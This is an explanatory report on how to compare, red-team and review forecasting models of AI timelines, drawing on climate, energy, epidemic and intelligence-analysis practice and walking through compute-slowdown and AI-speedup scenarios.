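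The new model also forecasts a slower takeoff. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The new central figure is 1.2, mainly because the team estimated the growth of research taste from how fast AI had moved through the human range on other skills.

New data then moved the forecasts earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Both kept the model's structure but raised their estimates of how fast time horizons were growing, and Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one.

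In August the team changed how the model finds the compute requirement. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds company revenue and coding uplift as alternatives to the time horizon. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers, and the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident.

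In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the team's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

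This time a single new measurement moved the forecast by more than a year, with the equations unchanged. The measurement is rough. METR would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace, and if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. The team has considered both wrong inputs and wrong equations as explanations for the model's failure but has not reached a firm conclusion.

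### How other fields compare models

Climate scientists have compared models systematically since the late 1980s. In a 1989 study, Robert Cess and colleagues applied the same uniform change in sea surface temperature to 14 atmospheric models and found that the models' sensitivity to it varied about threefold. They then separated the response of clear skies from that of cloudy skies. The models largely agreed about clear skies, and most of the disagreement came from clouds, so researchers knew which part of the models to examine. Later rounds, known as the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, also had every group run a small set of identical experiments.

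The Energy Modeling Forum, founded at Stanford University in 1976, brings modellers together with the people who use their results. Its first study examined how much an energy shortage would harm the economy. Models that had seemed to disagree in many ways turned out to differ mainly in the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs. To illustrate with invented numbers, if energy makes up 4% of the value of output and its supply is halved, output falls by about 4% with an elasticity of 0.5 and by 29% with an elasticity of 0.1. Forecasters of AI research are also arguing about an elasticity of substitution.

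Epidemic forecasters compare models under time pressure. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of deaths from dozens of teams, in one format and for the same places and dates. Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated 27 of the models in 2022. About a third were no more accurate than a simple baseline, and the models' relative accuracy changed over time. The hub's own combination of the forecasts was the most consistently accurate. A sister project, the Scenario Modeling Hub, gave teams common assumptions, such as those about vaccination, so that differences in their results reflected the models.

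The Forecast Hub could score a forecast within weeks, which nobody can do for forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. The climate and energy procedures are easier to apply to these forecasts, because reviewers can use them to explain why models disagree without knowing which model is right.

### Running the comparison

A comparison of AI forecasts could begin with one event whose date most of the models can estimate, such as when AI can do 99% of AI research. Each modeller would state how to convert their model's output to that date. Reviewers should leave a model out of the comparison of dates if no sensible conversion exists. Tadepalli's model, for example, doesn't give calendar dates, but reviewers can still include it in tests of feedback.

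Each team would then run its model twice, once with its own inputs and once with a common set for physical compute, algorithmic progress and the number of researchers. Any disagreement that disappears in the second run came from the inputs. Earlier re-estimates give a rough idea of how much might disappear. Cotra's date was originally 2052 and the default date of Davidson's model was 2040. With growth rates close to those measured by 2025 and the requirements unchanged, they become about 2032 and late 2034, which removes most of the gap and reverses the order. Part of the remaining gap comes from Davidson's higher requirement, and part probably comes from his cap on the share of computing power that developers can use for training. The two dates also still refer to different events.

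Shared scenarios can isolate the remaining differences, as the change in sea temperature did for climate models. Three would be especially useful:

- **No help from AI.** Switch off AI's contribution to research. Nothing changes in Biological Anchors or the Direct Approach. In the other dated models, the delay measures how much the forecast depends on feedback.
- **Frozen compute.** Hold physical computing power at its 2026 level. Tadepalli's model already does this. In the AI Futures Model it limits both training and experiments, while in GATE it removes the planner's main investment.
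- **A measured speedup.** Require AI to be accelerating progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, then compare what each model predicts for the following year.

The reviewer then swaps one component at a time between the two models, in both directions. Suppose model A forecasts transformative AI in 2030 and model B in 2036. If A with B's feedback rule gives 2034, and B with A's rule gives 2033, the rule accounts for three to four of the six years. The two figures differ because the rule interacts with the rest of each model. The reviewer should record both figures, the code version and who approved the swap, since a modeller may reasonably object that an equation moved to another model no longer means what it did.

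Kwa's list of differences from the AI Futures Model is a good start on such a record. Besides dropping the time horizon and research taste, he assumed that automated tasks never hold up the rest, that no amount of automated work makes up for an unfinished human task, and that automation approaches 100% without reaching it. He also noted that his treatment of labour and compute makes the forecast date earlier, while he made several of the other choices to be conservative. He did not publish the date after each change, so his 2032 forecast could mean that none of the changes matters much, as he suggests, or that large effects cancel out.

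### What agreement is worth

By early 2026, several methods gave roughly the same dates. The AI Futures Model gave late 2030 for an automated coder, Kwa's model 2032 for the automation of AI research, and GATE 2034 for artificial general intelligence. Davidson's model with newer inputs gave dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues make a similar observation about surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, writing that the shift towards earlier dates across "independent methods strengthens the signal", but they warn that all the methods have serious limitations.

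Agreement strengthens a conclusion only to the extent that the methods could have failed separately. If n models have equally large errors, and each pair of errors has a correlation of c, then averaging them is as informative as averaging this many independent models:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Seven models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.75 independent models. Adding seven similar models raises that number only to 1.87. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 leading climate models were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent ones. Nobody has made such an estimate for AI forecasts, but the models' shared origins suggest that the number would be low.

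Three of the seven models, Cotra's, Davidson's and *GATE*, base their compute requirements on the same reasoning. Davidson built on Cotra's anchors, and *GATE* credits Moravec and Cotra with inspiring its automation framework. If computation is a poor guide to ability, as Yudkowsky argued, all three are wrong for the same reason.

The Jones growth equation is just as widespread. Davidson, Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and Kwa all use a version of it. Tadepalli criticises how others measure research input but keeps the equation for how research turns into progress. If useful ideas run out abruptly instead of gradually becoming harder to find, none of these models will predict it. Golub similarly asked how GATE's conclusions would change if the exponential trends are really the early part of curves that level off.

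The models also share data. Epoch AI's measurements of compute and algorithmic progress are used in its own two models, in the re-estimates of Cotra's and Davidson's models, and for near-term compute growth in Kwa's. The AI 2027 model, its successor and Tadepalli's model all use METR's time horizons. Some of Kwa's inputs are "educated guesses from other AI timelines models", and his compute path after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Project's. His model is a useful test of whether the AI Futures Project's larger model needs its complexity, but the similarity of their dates is weak evidence that either is right.

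The team's November forecasts are a harder case, because they look like six methods reaching one conclusion.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup gained per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
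| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as their most important source, but it covers only one company, and two other rows also depend on what Anthropic or its staff reported. If people inside the company overestimate how much AI helps them, several of these dates are too early for the same reason. Another weakness is that the last row uses only runs that were very unlikely in the August model (under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs), and those runs may match the speedup for the wrong reasons. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

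Extrapolating revenue provides a more independent check. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that the leading companies' revenue, then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. This calculation doesn't use a compute requirement, time horizon or growth equation. It has an obvious flaw, since every earlier technology industry stopped growing at such rates long before it became most of the economy. But this flaw differs from those of the other methods, so the calculation's agreement with them is stronger evidence than agreement from another variant of the same model.

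### Weighting, averaging or displaying

Averaging the dates in the seven-model table would mix forecasts of automated coding with forecasts of the automation of the whole economy. It would also give the most weight to whichever group published the most versions of its model. Combining forecasts worked for the COVID-19 hub, which took their median for most of the period that Cramer and colleagues studied, because the teams predicted the same quantity and many of their errors cancelled out.

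Weights could correct for this if there were a fair way to set them. Climate scientists have moved in this direction. Several of their newer models warmed too fast to fit the historical record, so in its 2021 assessment the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected future temperatures by combining the models with observed warming and other evidence, rather than relying on the models' raw spread. For AI, the equivalent evidence is how well each model's intermediate predictions turn out. If one model gave a 4% chance to a speedup that then occurred and another gave it 20%, the second model's weight should rise fivefold relative to the first's. The actual adjustment should be smaller because METR's estimate is so uncertain, and a few such results cannot show which model will be right about later stages.

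For now, the best default is to show the models separately, group those derived from the same earlier model, and note which assumption causes each difference between their forecasts. In 1982, veterans of the Energy Modeling Forum summed up their experience as "modeling for insights, not numbers". If someone needs a single distribution, the reviewer can convert the forecasts to the same event, assign weight by group rather than by model, and publish the results with both equal and unequal weights. If changing the weights changes a decision, the person making it should know that it depends on the reviewer's judgement.

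The range of the displayed dates is not a confidence interval, because these models are not a random sample of all reasonable models. The two most elaborate, GATE and the AI Futures Model, both leave out shortages of training data. If such a shortage halted progress in 2028, the true date could be later than every date in the comparison, no matter how many models it included.

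## Running a red team on a forecast

One job of a red team is to find factors that all the models leave out, such as possible shortages of training data, because comparing the models won't reveal them.

Sarma and colleagues recommend such exercises for the leading AI forecasts because similar methods "have proven valuable in intelligence analysis". They don't name the methods, but they cite the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual of step-by-step instructions for analysts, and the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), in which a committee of American scientists advised the intelligence agencies on what they could learn from behavioural research.

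### The techniques

Most exercises start with a key assumptions check. The team writes down the current conclusion and every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. It then asks why each premise must be true and what could make it false, and keeps only the ones the conclusion can't do without. The CIA's example is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. Many people assumed the sniper was a white man acting alone from a white van, but the police arrested a Black man and a teenager in a blue car. In a timeline model, unstated premises, such as a growth rate that never changes, are often in the code.

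In devil's advocacy, one person argues against a consensus. The advocate sets out the main judgement and its evidence, picks the assumptions that look weakest, and checks the information behind them for errors and gaps. The advocate then collects evidence for a different conclusion and presents it to the group. If the flaws are serious, the advocate writes a separate paper, labelled as devil's advocacy so that nobody mistakes it for an ordinary assessment.

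Team A/Team B suits a long-running dispute between two established views. Each team makes the best case it can for one view, states its assumptions and reasoning, and notes what missing information would help. The teams then debate in front of an independent jury, which questions both and recommends further research. In AI forecasting, one team could argue that automated research can accelerate without more chips, and the other that experiments will always need more chips.

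Analysis of competing hypotheses is the best known of these methods. It comes from Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer. In Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the first step is for analysts with different perspectives to list the possible explanations, because people are poor at thinking of them all. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. List the evidence and draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item.
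2. Mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
3. Remove items that fit every hypothesis equally well, since they can't help to choose between them.
4. Rank the hypotheses by how little evidence there is against them, not by how much there is in favour.
5. Check whether the ranking depends on one or two items that could be wrong.
6. List future events that would change the ranking.

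If the three hypotheses are that transformative AI arrives before 2030, in the 2030s, or after the 2030s, rising benchmark scores fit all of them, so the reviewer discards that evidence at step 3. The reviewer would keep a sustained fall in the growth of computing power, because it fits some of the hypotheses better than others.

"What if" analysis assumes that an event widely considered unlikely has happened. The team works backwards, stating what must have occurred at each stage, and then lists signs that would show the event was coming.

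A team can apply the same idea to its own work with a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. Members imagine that the plan or forecast has failed, and each privately writes down reasons why. They then read these out in turn, which makes it easier for junior members to question a senior colleague's model. The US Army's *RT Handbook v6* includes the premortem among its red-team tools.

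### Do they improve judgement?

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a randomised test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half received up to half a day of training in competing-hypotheses analysis and then used it. The others used any method they liked. All of them had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining prior probabilities with evidence, the Conda tribe was the most likely answer, with a probability of 46%.

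| What the analysts did | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

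The technique made analysts more thorough but not noticeably more accurate. The difference in correct answers was three percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 points either way, so the technique could still moderately improve or reduce accuracy. The analysts also had only 14 months' experience on average.

They neglected the population shares because the method has no step for considering how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. In the tribe task, dividing the correct probabilities by the population shares shows that an analyst who used only the 12 facts should have found Conda and Acanda about equally likely. But Acanda was the smallest tribe, and its correct probability was only 8%. A red team could make the same mistake by counting evidence for a very early or very late date without asking how plausible that date was beforehand.

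The National Research Council had already raised this objection in 2011. It also warned that an analyst can make a favourite hypothesis look strong by surrounding it with unlikely ones, and that the same evidence can fit opposite explanations. For example, a country that puts its forces on alert may be preparing to attack or hoping to deter an attack, so analysts should estimate how probable the alert would be in each case.

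Welton Chang and colleagues made two broader criticisms in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018). The first is that biases come in opposite pairs, so a technique that always pushes against overconfidence will make underconfident analysts worse. The second is that splitting one judgement into many small ones gives analysts more chances to be inconsistent, which adds noise, or unsystematic variation in judgement. The experiment by Dhami and colleagues supports the second criticism, since nine of the 25 trained analysts reached conclusions that did not follow from their own analysis.

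Earlier studies were smaller. Dhami and colleagues report that one study of 24 people found less confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), but only among participants with no experience of analysis. Other studies tested 27 junior engineers or nine groups of three students.

RAND had examined structured analytic techniques as a group before its 2026 report on AI. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that the agencies did not systematically check whether the techniques worked. The few relevant studies had mixed results. For example, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments with military analysts and had little effect in the other. In a small sample of intelligence publications, those that used the techniques generally covered a broader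 range of outcomes. That breadth is useful for a red team, but it doesn't show that the publications were more often right.

The same review cites two experiments by Philip Tetlock in which writing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict. A red team can use them the same way, as long as nobody raises the probability of an outcome merely because someone described it vividly.

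Evidence on the premortem has a similar gap. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave more reasons for an event when they imagined it had definitely happened. Klein described this as a 30% improvement in correctly identifying reasons, but the experiment did not test whether the reasons were correct. In a 2010 study of 178 people, he and colleagues found that a premortem reduced confidence in a plan more than other kinds of criticism did, which is an improvement only if people were too confident before.

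### Assigned critics and real ones

In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing a member who really disagreed with groups containing a member told to play devil's advocate. They tried three versions of the role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any version of the advocate. In a related experiment, people who faced an assigned advocate tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held. This is one reason Artner and colleagues warn that devil's advocacy can increase confidence in the preferred hypothesis.

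An assigned critic may still be better than none. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. But if the organiser can find someone who thinks the forecast is wrong, that person should get the job. titotal's review of the AI 2027 timelines model was in effect an unassigned red-team exercise.

A red team whose members really disagree with a forecast is still inadequate if they all disagree in the same direction. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts examine the agency's secret data on Soviet forces and write rival estimates. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet strategic objectives. The organisers chose members known to take a grimmer view of the Soviet threat than the agency did.

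The panel predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. According to Anne Hessing Cahn's 1993 history of the exercise, it had 235. The panel also found no evidence that Soviet forces had deployed a system for detecting submarines without sound. It suggested that this absence might mean they had already deployed one, which left no observation that could count against its view.

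The CIA's own estimates were also too high. In 1989 the agency reviewed its forecasts from 1974 to 1986 and found that it had overestimated the pace of Soviet strategic modernisation every year. Team B therefore pushed the debate further in the direction of the existing error. It would have been more useful to appoint a third team to argue that the official figures were too high.

Sarma and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they claim that these methods have proven valuable. One of their two sources is a training manual, and the other says that agencies should test all such methods in realistic conditions. On this evidence, the techniques help people find more evidence and possible outcomes and record their reasoning, but nobody has shown that they reliably improve accuracy. A red team should therefore use them to generate objections, then test each objection against data or in the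 model.

### Five arguments for a later date

Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* is an AI forecasting example of criticism in a single direction. Kannegieter accepted the feedback loop in Davidson's takeoff model but gave five arguments for expecting automation later:

- Training data could get worse as AI-generated text fills the internet and copyright owners withdraw their work.
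- Models built with 2020 methods lack common sense, and more computation won't supply it.
- Automation would raise GDP less than Davidson assumed, leaving less money for further research.
- Adding researchers produces less extra progress than the model assumes.
- A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could stop the production of advanced chips.

The fourth argument is the best developed. In Davidson's model, research effort is raised to a power, called the parallelisation penalty, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At the default of 0.7, doubling the effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Kannegieter checked the paper by Tamay Besiroglu that the model's website cited for this input and found estimates of only 0.02 to 0.13. At 0.1, doubling the effort raises the rate of progress by only about 7%. Changing the input from 0.7 to 0.1 moved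 the forecast date of full automation from 2040 to 2045.

One reader tested this result and found that the same change added only two years with aggressive settings and three with the settings he preferred. Kannegieter agreed to describe the five years as the effect under Davidson's best-guess settings. Readers also pointed out that the penalty describes people working in parallel. If AI lets each researcher work twice as fast, no extra people are added who could duplicate work, so a low estimate based on human teams may not apply to AI assistance. Another reader added that AI systems can share what they learn almost instantly. These objections are strong because the model's acceleration comes from AI labour rather than hiring.

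The Taiwan argument is easier to quantify. Kannegieter estimated that losing TSMC, the island's chip manufacturer, would delay progress by about 20 months, and cited a forecast that gave a 30% probability of a full-scale invasion by 2030. Multiplying the two gives an average delay of about six months. He also cited an April 2023 survey in which scholars of international relations put the chance of an attack within a year at nearly 24%. No attack came in that year, but that is only weak evidence against a 24% forecast.

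Kannegieter supported the common-sense argument with ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which the best AI program had scored 31% by November 2023 and people averaged 84%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a similar hidden set, and 88% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, so Kannegieter may have been right that AI needed more than larger versions of the 2020 models. But o3's scores came 13 months later, and he gave no date by which failure to solve the puzzles would support a later forecast.

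None of the five arguments supported an earlier date, although data published in 2022 already showed that Davidson's growth rates were too low. Crox corrected those rates in 2025, which moved the date about five years earlier and roughly cancelled Kannegieter's five-year delay. A reader who saw only one of the two reviews would have shifted the forecast by about five years.

### A procedure for a timeline model

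A small team with a working copy of the model can follow these steps in a few weeks.

1. **Fix the target.** Write down the event, the forecast date, the probabilities and the version of the model. Each member privately records their own probabilities before anyone writes a scenario.
2. **List the assumptions.** Members first do a premortem separately, half of them for a forecast that proved too early and half for one that proved too late. They then go through the text and code together, and add anything important that the model leaves out.
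3. **Rate the support for each assumption.** Note whether it rests on measurements, on an inference from related data or on judgement.
4. **Rate its effect on the date.** Run the model with a plausible alternative in each direction, and record the change in years. If the model can't represent the alternative, say so.
5. **Write the scenarios.** Choose assumptions with weak support and a large effect. Work backwards from at least one early failure and one late failure.
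6. **Name a sign for each scenario.** State what to measure, who publishes it, what value would count and by when. Estimate how much more likely that value is if the scenario is true than if it is false.
7. **Send the results to the forecasters and record their answers.**

Step 6 adds a likelihood, which competing-hypotheses analysis leaves out. Suppose a team gives a late scenario a 25% chance, or odds of one to three. If the team then observes a sign three times as likely under that scenario as otherwise, the odds become even. A sign that is equally likely either way doesn't change the odds, even if it looks dramatic.

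One simple example is the forecast that time horizons will keep doubling every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, and reach a month of work by 2029. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen to this trend if computing power grew more slowly. Most of the entries in a first list come from this paper and the evidence from earlier reviews.

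| Assumption | Support | Effect on the 2029 date if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research and training keeps growing at its past rate | Measured up to 2025, but OpenAI's own plans implied a slowdown from about 2028 | About four years later |
| Each increase in compute keeps lengthening the time horizon by the same proportion | Two families of AI models, with some levelling off | Later, by several more years if compute also slows |
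| AI does not speed up AI research | METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic contradicts it | About a year earlier at the estimated speedup |
| Developers can still get enough good training data | Judgement | Later, by an unknown amount |
| Taiwan keeps supplying chips | No major interruption so far | Up to 20 months later |
| METR's tasks resemble ordinary work | Disputed, because the tasks are tidier | None for the measured horizon, but later for real jobs |

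The first and third assumptions are the best candidates for full scenarios because both have large effects, the evidence against them is specific, and they move the forecast date in opposite directions.

### A late failure: computing power slows down

The argument of Whitfill and colleagues starts with two quantities that determine the time horizon Y: training compute C and the quality of algorithms A. They multiply to give effective compute, so Y depends on A × C. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute of their own, E:

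dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

As in the other models, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ allows for diminishing returns to running more experiments at once. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so that λ × g(E) = β × g(A). In the long run, therefore,

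g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, and γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, then

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Halving the growth rate of compute, g, halves the growth rate of the time horizon, g(Y). Slower compute growth means smaller training runs and fewer experiments to improve the algorithms, and both slow the growth of the time horizon. Many forecasts include only the first effect. If λ/β is 0.95, an estimate the three researchers cite, a forecaster who halved compute growth but kept algorithmic progress at its old pace would predict that time horizon growth falls by 26% instead of 50%.

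The result depends on γ staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from the past, when compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates. They also tested it on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families in which developers trained models of different sizes with the same methods. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. They don't consider this decisive, because the test covers only two families and the line flattens slightly at the top.

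They based the size of the slowdown on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as *The Information* reported them in September 2025, and assumed that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. The one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

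The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the journey takes place after the slowdown. If a milestone is r years beyond the slowdown on the old trend, and growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate, then

delay = r × (1/f − 1)

If, for example, growth falls to 30% of its old rate, a milestone that was 1.5 years away is delayed by 3.5 years, and one that was three years away is delayed by seven. These are close to the published delays. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

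A suitable sign for this scenario is how fast leading companies' research and training compute grows. In OpenAI's data, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3-fold a year, and half that rate, measured in orders of magnitude, is 1.8-fold a year. If a company's research and training compute grows by less than 1.8-fold over a full year, the scenario has begun. The model also predicts that growth in time horizons will slow soon afterwards. If it doesn't, compute growth has slowed but the model's link between compute and progress is wrong.

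That link may already be weakening. Sarma and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of nearly five hours, above the trend. Reaching a month of work, about 167 hours, would take five more doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, that happens in late 2028, but at METR's later estimate of 131 days, it happens in September 2027. In that case a slowdown in 2028 would come too late to delay the one-month milestone. The faster trend also conflicts with the steady growth from which the researchers derived their result, unless growth in research compute sped up by a similar amount.

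### An early failure: AI does more of the research

The slowdown model's equation for algorithms has experimental compute as its only input, so adding a million automated researchers would have no effect. With a fixed stock of chips, the growth of time horizons would fade towards zero. The model therefore rules out a software-only acceleration by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues explicitly acknowledge. They chose the assumption because it is plausible and keeps the equations simple, and they state that the model is accurate only until such an acceleration begins.

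They also tried adding human researchers. Research input then combines compute and labour, each raised to a power that represents its weight. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year regardless of compute, halving compute growth reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

A red team should check the weights in that calculation. The researchers give labour two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third. These weights look reversed, because the 0.95 for λ/β comes from an earlier analysis, co-written by Whitfill, that reached this figure by giving compute two-thirds. In the late scenario, if compute grows 3.7-fold a year, swapping the weights raises the reduction only slightly, from 43% to 47%.

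Swapping the weights makes a large difference in an early scenario, where AI starts to add to research labour just as the growth of compute halves. To keep time horizons on their old trend, total research labour, human and automated, would have to grow about sixfold a year with the published weights and nearly fiftyfold with the weights swapped. Both figures assume that labour can replace compute without limit. If it can't, there may be no amount of labour that would keep time horizons on trend.

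The scenario runs backwards from a one-month time horizon in 2027. For that to happen, AI must have been doing much of the coding and experimental work at leading companies in 2026, and those companies must have had enough compute to test the additional ideas. Progress would then have sped up without a matching rise in compute. The rough 1.7-fold speedup inferred from METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic fits this description.

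A slowdown in compute and a speedup from AI could happen together, so the team should also combine the scenarios. The table shows how long it would take to make the same progress as three years on the old trend.

| Growth of compute | No extra help from AI | AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 3 years | 1.8 years |
| Falls to 30% of its old rate | 10 years | 5.9 years |

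Offsetting a slowdown this severe would take a 3.3-fold speedup, so a constant 1.7-fold speedup would not be enough. The 3.3 figure is also optimistic, because automated researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas. But if the speedup rises as AI improves, as in Davidson's model, the early scenario could still prove correct even after compute growth slows.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that transformative AI is arriving faster than expected, which are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either should lead planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. The first is easier to observe from outside. The second needs a definition, since a company could automate half of its research tasks while people still do the ones that take most of the time. Sarma and colleagues also warn against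 automatic tripwires, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. A red team that sees either sign should rerun the model and update the odds of each scenario.

### Recording the answers

A red team's objections are of little use if nobody knows how the forecasters responded. For each objection, the forecasters should say whether they accept it, what they changed, how far the forecast date moved and, if they reject it, what evidence would change their minds. The team should keep rejected objections in the record, because later data may show whether they were right. The table gives an example of such a record, using answers that the modellers and critics have already given.

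| Objection | Answer | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model ignores falling data quality | Davidson raised synthetic data as a remedy; Kannegieter agreed that a breakthrough there would help | Whether models trained on synthetic data keep improving on real tasks |
| Davidson's parallelisation penalty is too mild | New talent entering the field offsets some of the waste; Kannegieter accepted this as part of the picture | Whether estimates for human teams apply to AI assistance |
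| The slowdown model leaves out human researchers | Whitfill and colleagues added them and got a 45% fall instead of 50% | The weights on labour and compute |
| The slowdown model leaves out AI researchers | They acknowledged that the model fails once a software-only acceleration begins | Whether time horizons keep growing quickly when compute slows |
| Returns to compute may be falling | They refitted the curve and found longer delays | Results from more families of models |

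Numbers make such a record much harder to reinterpret later. The National Research Council notes that people give themselves the benefit of the doubt when their forecasts are ambiguous, and that words such as "likely" mean different things to different readers. Almost any outcome would fit "compute may slow down". But if the forecasters and the team's members each state a probability, such as 30%, that research compute at the leading company will grow less than 1.8-fold in 2028, the team can score them all in early 2029.

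## Setting up a standing review

Somebody has to keep the record of objections and answers, check that promised corrections appear, and repeat the review when the model changes. Volunteers have done parts of this work for the best-known forecasts, but nobody is responsible for it. A standing review would assign this work to a named group with a budget, agreed access and a fixed way of publishing. Forecasters and their funders have already tried several looser arrangements, which differ widely in cost and effect.

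### Commissions, contests and volunteers

Open Philanthropy employed both Cotra and Davidson, and it commissioned and published reviews of their work. Roodman, who objected to averaging the anchors, was one of its advisers. For two reports Davidson wrote in 2021, on AI timelines and on explosive economic growth, the foundation sought reviews from outside academics, including the philosopher Alan Hájek and the economists Robin Hanson and Ben Jones.

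Commissioning a review lets an expert read a draft closely while the modeller can still change it. However, the modeller's employer picks the reviewer and decides when outsiders see the result. Roodman wrote his review in April 2020, but it appeared in the public folder only after Cotra's August 2022 update. For more than two years, people cited her dates without being able to read the main objection she had considered and rejected.

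Prize contests let anyone take part. In 2022, organisers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, offered prizes for criticism of the movement's ideas. They received 341 entries and awarded about $120,000 to 31 of them. Lin's review of Biological Anchors won one of the top prizes. It did not lead to a new version of the model, but Sarma and colleagues still cited it four years later.

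Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest paid $225,000 for six essays on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Only one was mainly about timing. In it, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. Their argument is a useful independent check on the dates, but it doesn't test anyone's code or inputs, and contest organisers can't assign entrants to check the part of a model that most needs it.

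The AI 2027 team relied on private drafts for review, but few readers opened the timelines write-up, on which the team had spent roughly a twentieth of the effort it put into the scenario. The team also asked professional forecasters to look at the timelines model, but mainly for estimates of its inputs, and did not specifically ask about the equations. The forecasters then became co-authors. After publication, the team paid titotal $500 for corrections.

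| Arrangement | Who took part | Known cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's commissioned reviews | Its own advisers and outside academics | Not published | Cotra kept the averaging that Roodman opposed |
| 2022 criticism contest | 341 entrants, including Lin | $120,000 in prizes | No new version of Biological Anchors |
| 2023 AI Worldviews Contest | Six winning entries, one mainly on timing | $225,000 in prizes | No revision of a compute-based model |
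| Private drafts of *AI 2027* | Hundreds of commenters | Not published | Many changes to the scenario; errors in the timelines model remained |
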